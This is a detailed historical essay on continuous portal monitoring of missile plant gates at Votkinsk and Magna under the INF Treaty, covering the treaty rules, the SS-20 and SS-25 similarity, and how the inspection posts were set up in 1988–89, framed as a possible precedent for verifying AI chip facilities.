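# Continuous monitoring of missile plant gates at Votkinsk and Magna, the CargoScan dispute, and the case as a precedent for AI facilities

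## Background: the missiles, the two plants and the reason to watch a gate

Portal monitoring, which the treaties call continuous monitoring, is a way to check compliance with an arms treaty at the exit of a factory. Inspectors from the other country live beside the plant, watch its gate and fence around the clock, and examine every shipment big enough to hold a forbidden missile, but they do not enter the plant. Monitoring began on 2 July 1988, when American inspectors arrived at a missile assembly plant in Votkinsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. In March 1990 the two governments had a dispute over an American X-ray machine at the Votkinsk gate, but monitoring continued, later under a second treaty, until the last inspectors left on 4 December 2009. Researchers studying how states could verify an agreement on artificial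 intelligence have since taken up the idea for the factories that make AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) and for the data centres that house them.

### What the INF Treaty banned

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and never to have such missiles again (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban covered ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches onto a high arc, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small aircraft, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according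 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

The dispute began over the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe and much of Asia. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), Reagan's submission to the Senate, NATO decided in December 1979 to station American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe while the United States negotiated. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all its missiles of this class. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, returned in January 1985 and accepted the offer in July 1987. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), a history that the American inspection agency commissioned and its historian finished in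 1993, reports that the Soviet Union then eliminated 654 SS-20s.

From the day the treaty came into force, Article VI barred both countries from producing or flight-testing any missile of the banned class, and from producing any stage or launcher for one. The State Department's analysis, which went to the Senate with Reagan's message, interpreted "produce" as any industrial activity involving the construction of even a single missile, stage or launcher. This ban led to the inspections at a factory gate.

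### Stages, canisters and trucks

A ballistic missile of this class is a stack of rocket motors with a warhead section on top. Each motor, with its casing and nozzle, is a stage. The first stage burns out and falls away, the second ignites, and a third may follow. Other things being equal, an extra stage increases the range.

Older Soviet missiles such as the SS-4 ran on liquid fuel, and a crew in the field needed propellant tanks, an erector vehicle and a launch stand to fire one. The SS-20 burned solid fuel, which the manufacturer casts together with the oxidiser inside the motor casing, so each stage leaves the factory already fuelled. The Soviet Union shipped the SS-20 with its stages joined, in a launch canister, a sealed tube that protects the missile on the road and from which the crew fires it. According to the data the two governments exchanged in 1987, recorded in the Federation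 of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), the canister was 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres across, and weighed 42.7 tonnes with the missile inside.

In the field a heavy truck carried the canister, raised it upright and served as the launch pad. The SS-20 was hard to target because these trucks could leave their garages and disperse into the countryside. American inspectors could easily recognize the truck by its six axles, which are recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the detailed rulebook that the two governments concluded in December 1989. The axle count helped at the Volgograd plant that built the launchers, but not at Votkinsk, where missiles left by rail.

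### Why satellites could not check a factory

Each country already watched the other from above, chiefly with reconnaissance satellites. The treaty calls these methods "national technical means of verification", and both governments promised not to interfere with them.

Overhead observation worked fairly well for missiles in the field. One declassified issue of the CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* reported that 24 of 30 mobile missile bases were complete or nearly so, and recorded four SS-20 training exercises and three canisters partly raised inside their garages. The treaty made such monitoring easier by confining the banned missiles to declared locations until they were destroyed. An SS-20 anywhere else was a violation, whatever the reason it was there.

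A factory gives an analyst much less to see, because the work goes on under a roof and only a closed tube inside a railcar comes out. Analysts had faced a similar problem in the 1970s with the SS-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile that also travelled in a canister. A CIA report found that the SS-16 and the SS-20, both then in testing, had the same support vehicles and that only the canister differed. Another issue of the CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* distinguished them by the length of the canister's main body and the length and width of a smaller section attached to it. The same analysts found mock-ups at one SS-20 base that matched the real canister in size and configuration. Analysts could measure a canister in photographs, but they could not tell what was in it or whether it was empty.

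The treaty's drafters addressed part of this problem with a counting rule. A canister of the type used to launch an SS-20 counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved to the other side that it was empty. The rule did not address a banned missile in a canister of a permitted type.

The ban on flight tests gave some further protection. The State Department relied on it, arguing that a country that built missiles in secret could not test them realistically without likely detection, and would lose confidence that they worked. This argument works well for a new missile but less well for the SS-20, which the Soviet Union had tested, deployed and trained crews to fire for a decade.

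### Votkinsk: a banned missile and its permitted relative

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant stood in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled three of the banned missiles, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23, and was still making SS-20s when the negotiations ended. The Soviet declaration for 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing, lists 36 SS-20s at Votkinsk "in various stages of manufacture".

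Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25 (Topol in Russian), a mobile intercontinental missile. Its range of more than 5,500 kilometres put it outside the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union planned to keep making it. If the plant had simply closed, satellites might have been enough to confirm it.

The SS-25 and the SS-20 looked alike from the outside. According to Harahan's chapter on the gate inspections, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages were physically similar, their canisters were close in size and weight, and the railcars that carried them out of the plant resembled each other. Inside the canister, the SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long rather than 2.87, a difference of 20 centimetres in a canister more than 19 metres long.

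(The 1987 data exchange gives a different figure, 4.60 metres, for the second stage of the SS-20. The likeliest explanation is that the two numbers measure different things, perhaps the motor casing in one case and the whole stage with its connecting sections in the other, but that is a guess. The 2.87 and 3.07 come from one source and presumably from one way of measuring, so the comparison between them should hold.)

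A ban on producing any stage of an SS-20 could also have covered the SS-25, so the negotiators wrote an exception into Article VI. A country may produce a permitted missile with one stage, but no more than one, that is "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. This let the Soviet Union keep the SS-25's first stage. An inspector who could measure the second stage through the canister wall could therefore tell a legal shipment from an illegal one.

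The Americans feared that a crew at Votkinsk might put an SS-20 into an SS-25 canister and send it out as an SS-25. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-25 as slightly larger, so the smaller missile would presumably fit. The canister could then go to an SS-25 base, where the INF Treaty gave inspectors no access. To guard against this, the treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year, for at most three years, to open the garage roofs at those bases and roll out the missiles for satellites to see. It also let American inspectors monitor the factory gate, where they could eventually use an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the stage inside its closed canister.

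The gate was also the only access the inspectors had there. The treaty's other inspections covered bases, depots and repair shops but excluded missile production plants. One can see why a host would insist on that at Votkinsk, which was assembling some of the most modern missiles in the Soviet arsenal. Monitoring the gate protected those secrets. A missile that never leaves the factory cannot be deployed, so checking what leaves is enough if the inspectors cover every exit and can recognise the forbidden object when it passes. The first condition was fairly easy to meet, since a 19-metre canister weighing more than 40 tonnes is too large to take out through a side door. The second was harder because of those 20 centimetres.

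A plant could in principle build banned missiles and keep them indoors until its government abandoned the treaty, and watching the gate would not reveal them. The treaty forbade this too, since it allowed no banned missiles at production plants from 30 days after it came into force. But inspectors at the gate had no means of checking the plant's halls.

### Magna: the counterpart

Unlike the Soviet Union, the United States was not assembling any permitted ground-launched missile that could pass for a banned one, so verification alone gave Soviet inspectors much less reason to be stationed outside an American factory. The treaty reflects this difference. Votkinsk falls under a clause for plants that do final assembly of a missile with a stage that looks like one from a banned missile. Magna falls under the next clause, which applies where a country has no such plant and offers "an agreed former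 missile production facility" instead.

The agreed facility was Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, a small industrial city 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. It was one of several rocket motor plants in the Hercules Bacchus Works and made the motors for the Pershing II from 1982 to 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another part of Harahan's history, that work stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty came into force. The American declaration for November 1987 therefore lists no missiles at Magna, compared with the 36 unfinished SS-20s at Votkinsk.

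The inspectors were also looking for different things. The Pershing II travelled in separate stages, without a launch canister, and the treaty counted its longest stage as a whole missile. That stage was 3.68 metres long and weighed 4.15 tonnes, less than a sixth as much as an SS-20's first stage. So the Soviet inspectors at Magna were watching for a fairly small motor from a line that had already shut down, while the Americans at Votkinsk had to pick out a large missile that a nearly identical one could conceal.

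Harahan says Magna was included for reciprocity. Neither country had ever put its arms factories under round-the-clock foreign inspection, and the treaty gave nearly every right to both sides. Including Magna was a real concession by the United States, since it became the only American defence plant ever to have Soviet inspectors continuously at its gate. In practice, what one side did at Votkinsk also affected what the other did at Magna, and vice versa.

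On 15 January 1988, Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, to send American inspectors to Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that met in Geneva at either side's request to settle compliance questions and agree on technical changes to the inspection procedures. These changes could take effect without further ratification.

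## 1987: the right to watch the gate, as the INF Treaty wrote it

A single paragraph of the INF Treaty, Article XI(6), grants the right to keep inspectors outside the plants at Votkinsk and Magna. Section IX of the attached Protocol on Inspection, which has the same legal force as the treaty, sets the working rules. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces both, along with a minute of 12 May 1988 in which the two governments settled questions that had come up during ratification. In these texts, the inspecting Party is the state that sends the inspectors, and the inspected Party is the state whose plant they watch.

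### Which plant, and from when

Article XI(6) gave each country the right to monitor the gates of "any facility" where the other assembled a missile with a stage like a banned one. In 1987 Votkinsk was the only such plant. If the Soviet Union had started assembling the SS-25 somewhere else, the United States would have gained the right to monitor that plant too, so moving production would not have ended the monitoring.

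Monitoring could begin on 1 July 1988, 30 days after the treaty came into force. The inspected Party had until 1 December, six months after entry into force, to make sure that the other side could set up a permanent monitoring system. The inspectors could therefore arrive months before most of their equipment, and CargoScan, the most important equipment at Votkinsk, was not ready by December.

### One gate big enough for a missile

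The inspected Party had to keep an agreed perimeter around the plant and choose one portal in it. At most one railway line and one road could pass through the portal, no more than 50 metres apart, so one small team could watch both. Every vehicle able to hold a banned missile had to leave through the portal. The plant could keep two other exits for smaller traffic, and the inspecting Party could put sensors on them. Inspectors could also patrol the perimeter and stand at the exits. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and only after the inspected Party had told the inspectors.

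The inspecting Party could keep up to 30 people at the site, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. Outside the fence it could put up three buildings for a data centre and headquarters, totalling no more than 150 square metres of floor space, and one storage building of up to 500 square metres. The host had to supply electricity, water, heating, concrete, lumber and at least two telephone lines if the inspecting Party asked for them and paid.

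The Protocol also lists the equipment that the inspecting Party could install:

- weight sensors, vehicle sensors, surveillance systems and devices for measuring vehicles, at all the exits;
- equipment at the portal to measure the length and diameter of a missile stage inside its canister;
- "non-damaging image producing equipment" at the portal, to image the contents of a canister;
- a main and a back-up power supply;
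- data authentication devices, which let the owner of a sensor confirm that its readings are genuine and that nobody has altered them.

Authentication mattered because the sensors and their cables were on the host's territory. The Protocol forbade the host to interfere with them, and authentication gave the inspectors a way to notice if it did.

The phrase about image producing equipment does not mention X-rays and would cover any technique that could form an image through a canister wall without harming the missile. Section IX also does not limit how much of the missile an image could show. The two governments left such details to later talks, which produced the Memorandum of Agreement of December 1989.

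### A railcar at the gate

Suppose a railcar is about to leave Votkinsk. Section IX takes it through up to four steps.

1. Before the car reaches the portal, the Soviet side must declare it if it is large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20. The declaration states whether the load includes a missile, or a missile stage, at least as large and as heavy as the banned one. It does not have to name the type.
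2. The American inspectors may weigh and measure the car, whether or not the Soviet side has declared it. If it is too small or too light to hold an SS-20, it leaves without further inspection. Either shortfall is enough.
3. If the car is large and heavy enough but the Soviet side has declared that it holds no such missile, the inspectors may look inside. If they find no container or covered object big enough to hide an SS-20, the car leaves. If they do find one, the Soviet side has to demonstrate that it is not an SS-20 and does not contain one.
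4. If the Soviet side has declared a missile, the inspectors may weigh and measure the canister and image its contents. Their instruments must stay outside the canister, and they must not damage the missile. A Soviet escort observes and certifies the measurements.

Under the Protocol, the burden of proof depends on what the host declares. If the host says a crate holds machinery, the host must prove it, since it can usually open the crate without revealing much. If the host declares a missile, it has secrets to protect, so the inspectors must check for themselves, using only instruments on the outside.

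The wording was the same for both plants, but the size that counted as "large enough" differed greatly. At Votkinsk it was set by the SS-20's launch canister, and very little except a missile railcar would come near that size. At Magna it was set by the longest stage of the Pershing II, which could fit in an ordinary truck. The Soviet inspectors therefore had the right to look into many more vehicles than the Americans did.

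### The gap between a missile and its canister

Basing the minimum size for inspection on the canister created a problem at Votkinsk. Without its canister and front section, an SS-20 was 14 metres long, about five metres shorter than the canister. A bare missile in a 16-metre crate would have been too small to qualify for inspection.

The minute of May 1988 addressed this. The Soviet side assured the United States that, as long as monitoring lasted, no shipment leaving a monitored Soviet plant would have dimensions between those of the bare missile and those of the canister. On that basis the United States agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister. A load of in-between size would have broken the assurance, and inspectors could detect one with a tape measure.

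A single SS-20 stage was shorter than 14 metres, so neither the assurance nor the inspections covered it. According to the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the words "longest stage" in Section IX applied only to missiles that moved in separate stages, such as the Pershing II, and not to the SS-20. The treaty still banned production of SS-20 stages, but on the wording of these texts the plant could have shipped them one at a time without an inspection at the gate. The Soviets would then have needed a second, hidden plant to join the stages and load them into canisters. That would have been a much larger undertaking than hiding a finished SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, which inspections at the gate could stop.

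### Eight openings a year

Section IX let the inspectors image every declared missile, but they could have a canister opened to look at the missile directly ("interior viewing") only eight times per calendar year. (Harahan's chapter on the Federation of American Scientists site gives the limit as eight per "treaty year", but the Protocol clearly specifies calendar years.) The inspectors chose which canister to open, and according to Harahan the random choice was meant to deter the Soviet Union from hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

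During a viewing, the host opened the front end of the canister and left the missile inside. The inspectors then measured the length and diameter of the missile's stages by a method that the two sides still had to agree on. The May 1988 minute describes the tool as "an optical or mechanical measuring device".

The measurements had to show whether the missile was an SS-20, and whether more than one of its stages resembled a stage of a banned missile, which would have broken the exception in Article VI that allowed the SS-25. The second test mattered because a builder could in principle have put a third stage on top of two SS-20 stages and called the result a new intercontinental missile.

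Until an imaging system worked, inspectors could see inside a canister only during these eight viewings. The chance that eight random openings would catch a single banned missile depended on how many missiles left the plant each year, which a later section covers along with CargoScan.

### If the two sides disagreed

Section IX does not specify what happens when inspectors are unsatisfied and the host wants the railcar to leave. Another section of the Protocol, on short inspections of missile bases, bars any vehicle able to carry a banned item from leaving until the team has inspected it, but Section IX has no such rule. Harahan describes the Soviet inspectors at Magna as having the right to stop vehicles above a certain size, and a right to measure a vehicle does imply that it must wait while being measured. But the Protocol sets no time limit for an inspection at the portal, and inspectors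 are to keep delays to a minimum when they weigh and measure.

The treaty let the two sides record disagreements in writing. An inspector who found something ambiguous could ask the escort to clarify it. Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader had to give the escort a report in English and Russian with the number of declared missile shipments that had left through the portal, any measurements of their canisters, and the results of any interior viewings. The host could add written comments, and both sides signed. Questions that could not be settled at the gate could go to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, but by then the railcar might be hundreds of kilometres away.

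This was a weakness in the text. The procedure works well when the equipment is running and the two sides agree on how to use it, but in March 1990 they disagreed.

### What the host kept

The Protocol kept the inspectors out of the plant and set several smaller limits, mostly on the people and equipment the other side brought in.

Each country gave the other a list of up to 200 of its own citizens whom it proposed as monitoring inspectors. The receiving country had 20 days to reject anyone it found unacceptable, and the Protocol did not require it to give a reason for rejecting a monitoring inspector. If an inspector later broke the inspection rules or committed a crime on its territory, the receiving country could require the other side to withdraw that person at once.

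Equipment went through a similar check. When it arrived in the country, escorts examined it in the inspectors' presence to make sure that it could not do anything unconnected with the treaty. If it could, the host impounded it until the team left the country. A sensor that weighs railcars, for example, could also house a radio receiver. This check was less useful for an imaging system, because the function the treaty permitted, seeing inside a missile canister, was itself close to espionage. The host would also want to control how much the images revealed.

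Escorts decided where the inspectors could go. With permission, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure, and the host could send an escort along. They had to avoid interfering with work at the plant, and they could not disclose what they learned unless their own government allowed it. The inspecting Party paid for its inspectors' meals, lodging, transport and medical care.

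In exchange, the inspectors received much of the protection that diplomats enjoy. The host could not arrest them, search their living quarters or offices, or read their papers. Without these protections, a government could have put pressure on a team that lived on its territory for months at a time. Because of these limits, the host guarded against spying mainly by refusing people and equipment at the start and escorting the inspectors afterwards.

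### Thirteen years, or twelve months without a missile

The right to monitor ran for 13 years after the treaty came into force, until 1 June 2001. The treaty itself, including its ban on these missiles, had no end date.

Both countries' right to monitor would also end earlier if, after the treaty's second year, neither did final assembly of a missile with a lookalike stage for 12 consecutive months. On the most natural reading, the earliest this could happen was June 1991. The clause follows from the reason for the inspections, because if Votkinsk no longer made the SS-25, a missile canister of that size leaving the plant would be suspicious in itself.

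The right to monitor came back if assembly resumed, but the host then had six months to make a permanent monitoring system possible. A country that restarted production could therefore have shipped several months' output before the other side's equipment was back in place.

The White House analysis words this clause differently from the treaty. In the analysis, if "a Party" stops assembly for 12 months, monitoring ends at that country's own plants. The United States was not assembling any missile of this kind, so under that wording the Soviet inspectors at Magna could have lost their right in 1991 while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk. The treaty, which bound the two governments, uses "neither Party", so both posts depended on whether either country was still assembling such missiles. Harahan also reads the clause this way. In practice, the SS-25 line at Votkinsk kept the Magna post open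 too.

### How a wide proposal became a gate

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The foreword to Kokeyev and Androsov's *Verification the Soviet Stance its Past Present and Future*, a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, describes a "dramatic change" in that position after 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet negotiators accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle, and the United States then had to decide what to ask for.

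In March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva presented a verification plan that included a "permanent presence" of each country's officials in the other. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that administration officials privately expected this to mean about 200 people on each side, at six to 14 facilities where the missiles were produced, assembled, stored, maintained and deployed. The plan also allowed visits to any suspect site at short notice, with no right to refuse. One official conceded that the Soviet Union could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, and said the United States would then demand to see the KGB's. He expected both sides to show restraint.

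Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package, which also raised difficulties at home. Senator Dale Bumpers argued that Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter privately owned defence plants, but Pentagon officials doubted that one was needed.

The Soviet response was more welcoming than the Americans expected. In April, Soviet negotiators put forward a draft treaty with what the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal* called sweeping provisions for verification and inspection. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, and open its missile inventories and facilities to inspection. An account on the History News Network reports that the Soviet side surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal, and that documents from the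 talks show the Soviets were willing to go beyond the American position.

The final treaty was much narrower than the March plan. Each side could keep 30 inspectors at one plant, instead of some 200 at up to 14 facilities. The treaty kept short-notice visits, with a quota of 20 a year for the first three years, but only to sites that the two countries had declared. It dropped the right to visit any suspect site.

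The White House analysis attributes the exclusion of missile plants from all other inspections to the United States, which insisted on it "for reasons of national security", although the Soviet Union also had good reasons to want its plants closed. This is strong evidence, because the administration had little reason to claim credit for limiting verification when it was presenting the treaty to a Senate that cared a great deal about it. Washington's reason for giving up its demand for unlimited access is less certain. A plausible explanation is that the demand became less attractive once the Soviet Union might accept it, because Soviet inspectors would then have had the same access to American plants.

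The change seems to have come late. The contents list of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) puts suspect-site inspections and portal monitoring among the issues for the last stage of the talks. Portal monitoring shares a heading with the similarity between the SS-20 and SS-25 stages. By then the Americans had a specific problem, since Soviet negotiators had declared that production of the SS-25 would continue. The Soviet negotiators designated Votkinsk as the plant to be monitored.

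Harahan also credits the Soviet side with the technical solution. In his account, Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed that American inspectors at Votkinsk operate approved sensors and non-damaging imaging devices to weigh and measure the railcars and show the length and diameter of the missile inside. Harahan wrote for the American inspection agency, so he had no obvious motive to credit the Soviets with the idea. If he is right, his account complicates the 1990 dispute, in which the Soviet Union objected to how an American imaging device worked. But agreeing to an image that shows a missile's length and diameter is different from agreeing to whatever a particular machine can reveal, and Section IX did not distinguish between the two.

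Thomas Halsted, a former public affairs director of the US arms control agency, argued in January 1988 that the treaty's supporters had oversold its inspections. His article, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, argued that an inspection that finds nothing may not reassure anyone, since a suspicious government can conclude that the other side has hidden the evidence. He aimed this mainly at short-notice visits, and it has less force against a permanent post. Inspectors at a portal check every large shipment rather than following up a particular suspicion, so a year without a violation gives their government some evidence about the whole output of the plant.

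Halsted also argued that the Soviet Union had little reason to smuggle out SS-20s, because the SS-25 could hit any target the SS-20 could and no treaty in force limited how many SS-25s it built. This is a good argument for 1988, but it would be much weaker if a later treaty capped the SS-25, because a hidden SS-20 would then add to what the Soviet Union could openly deploy. The two governments were already negotiating limits on long-range missiles in the talks that led to START I.

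## 1988 to 1989: the inspectors move in at Votkinsk and Magna

Monitoring began less than seven months after the signing of the INF Treaty, and neither government had ever run or hosted a post of this kind. In February 1988 General Roland Lajoie, director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, set up a separate directorate for the two plants. Its senior officers were Colonel Douglas Englund of the Army and Colonel George Connell of the Marine Corps. Both spoke fluent Russian and had served as military attachés in Moscow, and they took turns commanding the American post at Votkinsk.

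Each side began visiting the other's plant in February. According to Harahan's account on the Federation of American Scientists site, American officials went to Votkinsk on 4 February. Two weeks later Vladimir Sadovnikov, the general director of the Votkinsk Production Association, flew to Utah with two colleagues to discuss site preparation and medical care. In April a Soviet delegation toured Magna, then went to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to see a full-scale model of the equipment the Americans proposed for Votkinsk. Two weeks after that Englund and Connell visited Votkinsk, where they watched a test of railway scales and examined a Soviet device for measuring missile stages.

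### Votkinsk: the first summer

The first American team at Votkinsk had 24 members. Five arrived on 21 June to survey the site and find a hotel, and Englund followed on 2 July with 18 more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of Harahan's history. In *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, team member Scott Ritter, then a Marine lieutenant, remembers an empty field, with one road and one railway line leading to the main gate of a walled plant.

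The team lived in a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts drove the inspectors 15 kilometres to the plant by bus for each shift. The American compound covered about two and a half acres, 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit and beside the railway and the road. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal day and night from a temporary Soviet building, and the team also patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Inspectors always worked in pairs, which the American side required but the treaty did not. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement.

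Section IX of the Protocol already specified what the first inspectors could measure and when, so Ritter's recollection that they had no agreed procedures is too strong. But the detailed rules, such as how to measure a stage or patrol a fence, came only with the Memorandum of Agreement, almost 18 months after the team arrived. Until then, Englund and his deputy worked out the details in frequent meetings with Anatoly Tomilov, who represented the Soviet defence industry ministry and the plant, and Vyacheslav Lopatin, who helped coordinate the inspections on the Soviet side.

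Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year into the treaty, that inspectors stopped a missile railcar, measured it, climbed in and measured the canister. When they used one of their eight interior viewings, the car went into a special building where the front dome of the canister came off. The third stage, at the front, hid the second stage, which had the distinguishing 20 centimetres. The two governments were still negotiating over an instrument that inspectors could push past the third stage to measure the second.

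So for the first year, inspectors could establish less from a viewing than the treaty had promised. Seeing a third stage ruled out an ordinary SS-20 but not a hybrid built on two SS-20 stages. Lajoie thought this kind of smuggling was an unlikely way to cheat, because Votkinsk was the only place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans were permanently stationed.

The inspectors counted the declared missile shipments in their monthly reports, but the treaty's secrecy rule kept the totals private, and Harahan's chapter does not give the number of missiles that left Votkinsk. Ritter says the Defense Department objected when he drew on inspection reports for a journal article in 1991, and that he then abandoned a book on Votkinsk. He published one only after both countries had left the treaty in 2019.

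### Contractors at the gate

For the first six weeks the On-Site Inspection Agency staffed the post with its ordinary inspection teams, sending a new one every 15 days. In mid-August employees of Hughes Technical Services Company, a subsidiary of the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, began to replace them. Within a month 23 of the 30 permitted inspectors were Hughes staff. They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and cooks. Military officers from the agency, about five at a time, commanded the site and dealt with Soviet officials.

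The decision to hire a company dated from the month the treaty was signed, when a small task force under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended it. The task force's leader had instructions to keep the new agency small, according to Harahan's history on the Federation of American Scientists site. *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain who interviewed the site commanders and the contractor's managers, adds that the armed forces would have had to create new specialties to teach the skills the work needed. Early plans had assumed up to six sites and 400 trained people, which would have been a long commitment for an unusual job.

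Harahan puts the contract at $1.8 million, which looks like the price of the opening phase. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians 'Willing to Sacrifice' Will Go to the Soviet Union* reported in June 1988 that Hughes would get $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if the Air Force extended the contract to five years. The Air Force awarded the contract in June, after the treaty was in force, so the agency's own teams had to cover the summer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *Arms Control* (1991) that the inspectors, escorts and linguists for any future treaty would need to be identified and hired four to six months before it took effect.

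More than 300 Hughes employees sent résumés for about 25 places. Jerry Porter, who led the company's team, told the newspaper that he could have had better technicians but chose patient, personable people. He offered 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, for nine weeks, followed by three weeks off in Western Europe. Families could not come.

The limit of 30 caused trouble as soon as the equipment began to arrive. Jim Saunders, the Hughes programme manager, told Trembley that installing a system and running it require different kinds of people, but he had to do both with the same staff. For later treaties he wanted the limit raised to 40 or 45 during construction. The two governments had fixed one number for the whole 13 years, although the post needed the most people at the start.

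### Wiring the portal

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, had built the monitoring system as a demonstration before anyone knew what the treaty would require. Its planners assumed that the Soviet Union would admit very few Americans, so they automated as much as they could. One version would have sent video and sensor data by satellite to inspectors in the United States and kept only a few technicians on site. The treaty then allowed 30 resident inspectors but left little time to set up the posts, so the US government shipped the demonstration system to Votkinsk. The system lacked most of the drawings, parts lists and manuals that normally come with military equipment, so Hughes had to reconstruct them with Sandia while installing the hardware.

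Soviet engineers prepared the ground, and the inspectors spent thousands of hours digging conduits, pouring foundations and laying cable. By June 1989, according to Harahan's chapter on the Federation of American Scientists site, the following were in use:

- loops and other sensors in the ground, which set off an alarm in the data centre when a vehicle left the plant;
- closed-circuit television cameras;
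- traffic lights and semaphore gates, which controlled vehicles at the portal;
- infrared profilers for the road and the railway, which recorded the outline of each passing vehicle so that a computer could compare it with the dimensions of an SS-20.

The profiler picked out vehicles large enough to matter, so inspectors had to measure only those few by hand. The profiler could not tell an SS-25 railcar from an SS-20 railcar.

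The treaty also allowed scales, but the United States decided not to install them for either the railway or the road. Harahan does not give the reason, but weight would have done little to distinguish two such similar missiles. CargoScan could have distinguished them, but it was still not operating at the end of the first year. The US government did not regard its monitoring as fully operational until CargoScan was working.

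### Flying in a village

Nearly everything else the Americans used came by air. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten C-141 cargo planes to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, with furnishings and equipment for the permanent compound. It was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit (about minus 39 Celsius), with three to four feet of snow on the ground. Soviet crews helped unload the cargo and take it to Votkinsk. Trembley counted more than 400 tons of equipment and supplies over 15 months, on three C-5 flights, 12 C-141 flights and at least 12 flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot. The airlift cost about $1.1 million.

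The agency had planned to buy food as close to the site as possible. The shops of Votkinsk sold it bread, potatoes, eggs and seasonal vegetables, but not enough for 30 people. It then turned to a Moscow organisation that supplied foreign embassies. An order placed on 13 December 1988 arrived on 25 March 1989 with ten of the 20 items requested. The next order took 40 days and brought less than a third of what was requested, plus seven items that had not been ordered. A third, in June, took two weeks and was half complete. After that, the inspectors brought in 6,000 to 8,000 pounds of food and supplies every three weeks from an American military shop at Rhein-Main air base in West Germany, on the flights that changed the crew.

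Only two telephone lines ran from Votkinsk to the US embassy in Moscow, and in some seasons the connection to the United States did not work at all. Hughes had planned to track its spare parts through computers linked by modem, but the lines were too poor. Inspectors going on leave carried the records out on floppy disks instead, so the company's stock lists in California could be three weeks out of date.

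The monitoring equipment rarely failed. Saunders told Trembley that most breakdowns were in the kitchen's stoves, refrigerators and ice machine. Nobody in Votkinsk could repair American appliances, so the sensor technicians had to fix them too.

Soviet construction crews built the permanent quarters, and the Americans moved in at the start of April 1989. Ritter describes four two-storey buildings, a data centre, a warehouse and a heated structure for opening canisters on what had been the empty field. On 10 June the Americans held an open house, and more than 200 people came. The Federation of American Scientists text of Harahan's history quotes several speeches. V. G. Tolmachev, the director of the missile plant, said that the two governments had been "reconstructed here in miniature". General Vladimir Medvedev, who headed the Soviet centre responsible for the inspections, said that two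 years earlier few people would have believed that such groups could stand at the gates of missile factories.

### Magna: a fence inside a working factory

Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other Soviet inspectors landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988, the same day Englund reached Votkinsk. State and city officials, reporters and local people met them at the airport. Samarin delayed the start of monitoring until 5 July out of respect for the American national holiday.

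The American preparations mostly involved separating one plant from its neighbours. Hercules Plant Number 1 was still making other rocket motors and stood inside a larger complex that the treaty did not cover. The On-Site Inspection Agency and Hercules enclosed the 185 acres of the former Pershing II area with a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long. They also built the portal road and kept the two smaller exits that the treaty allowed.

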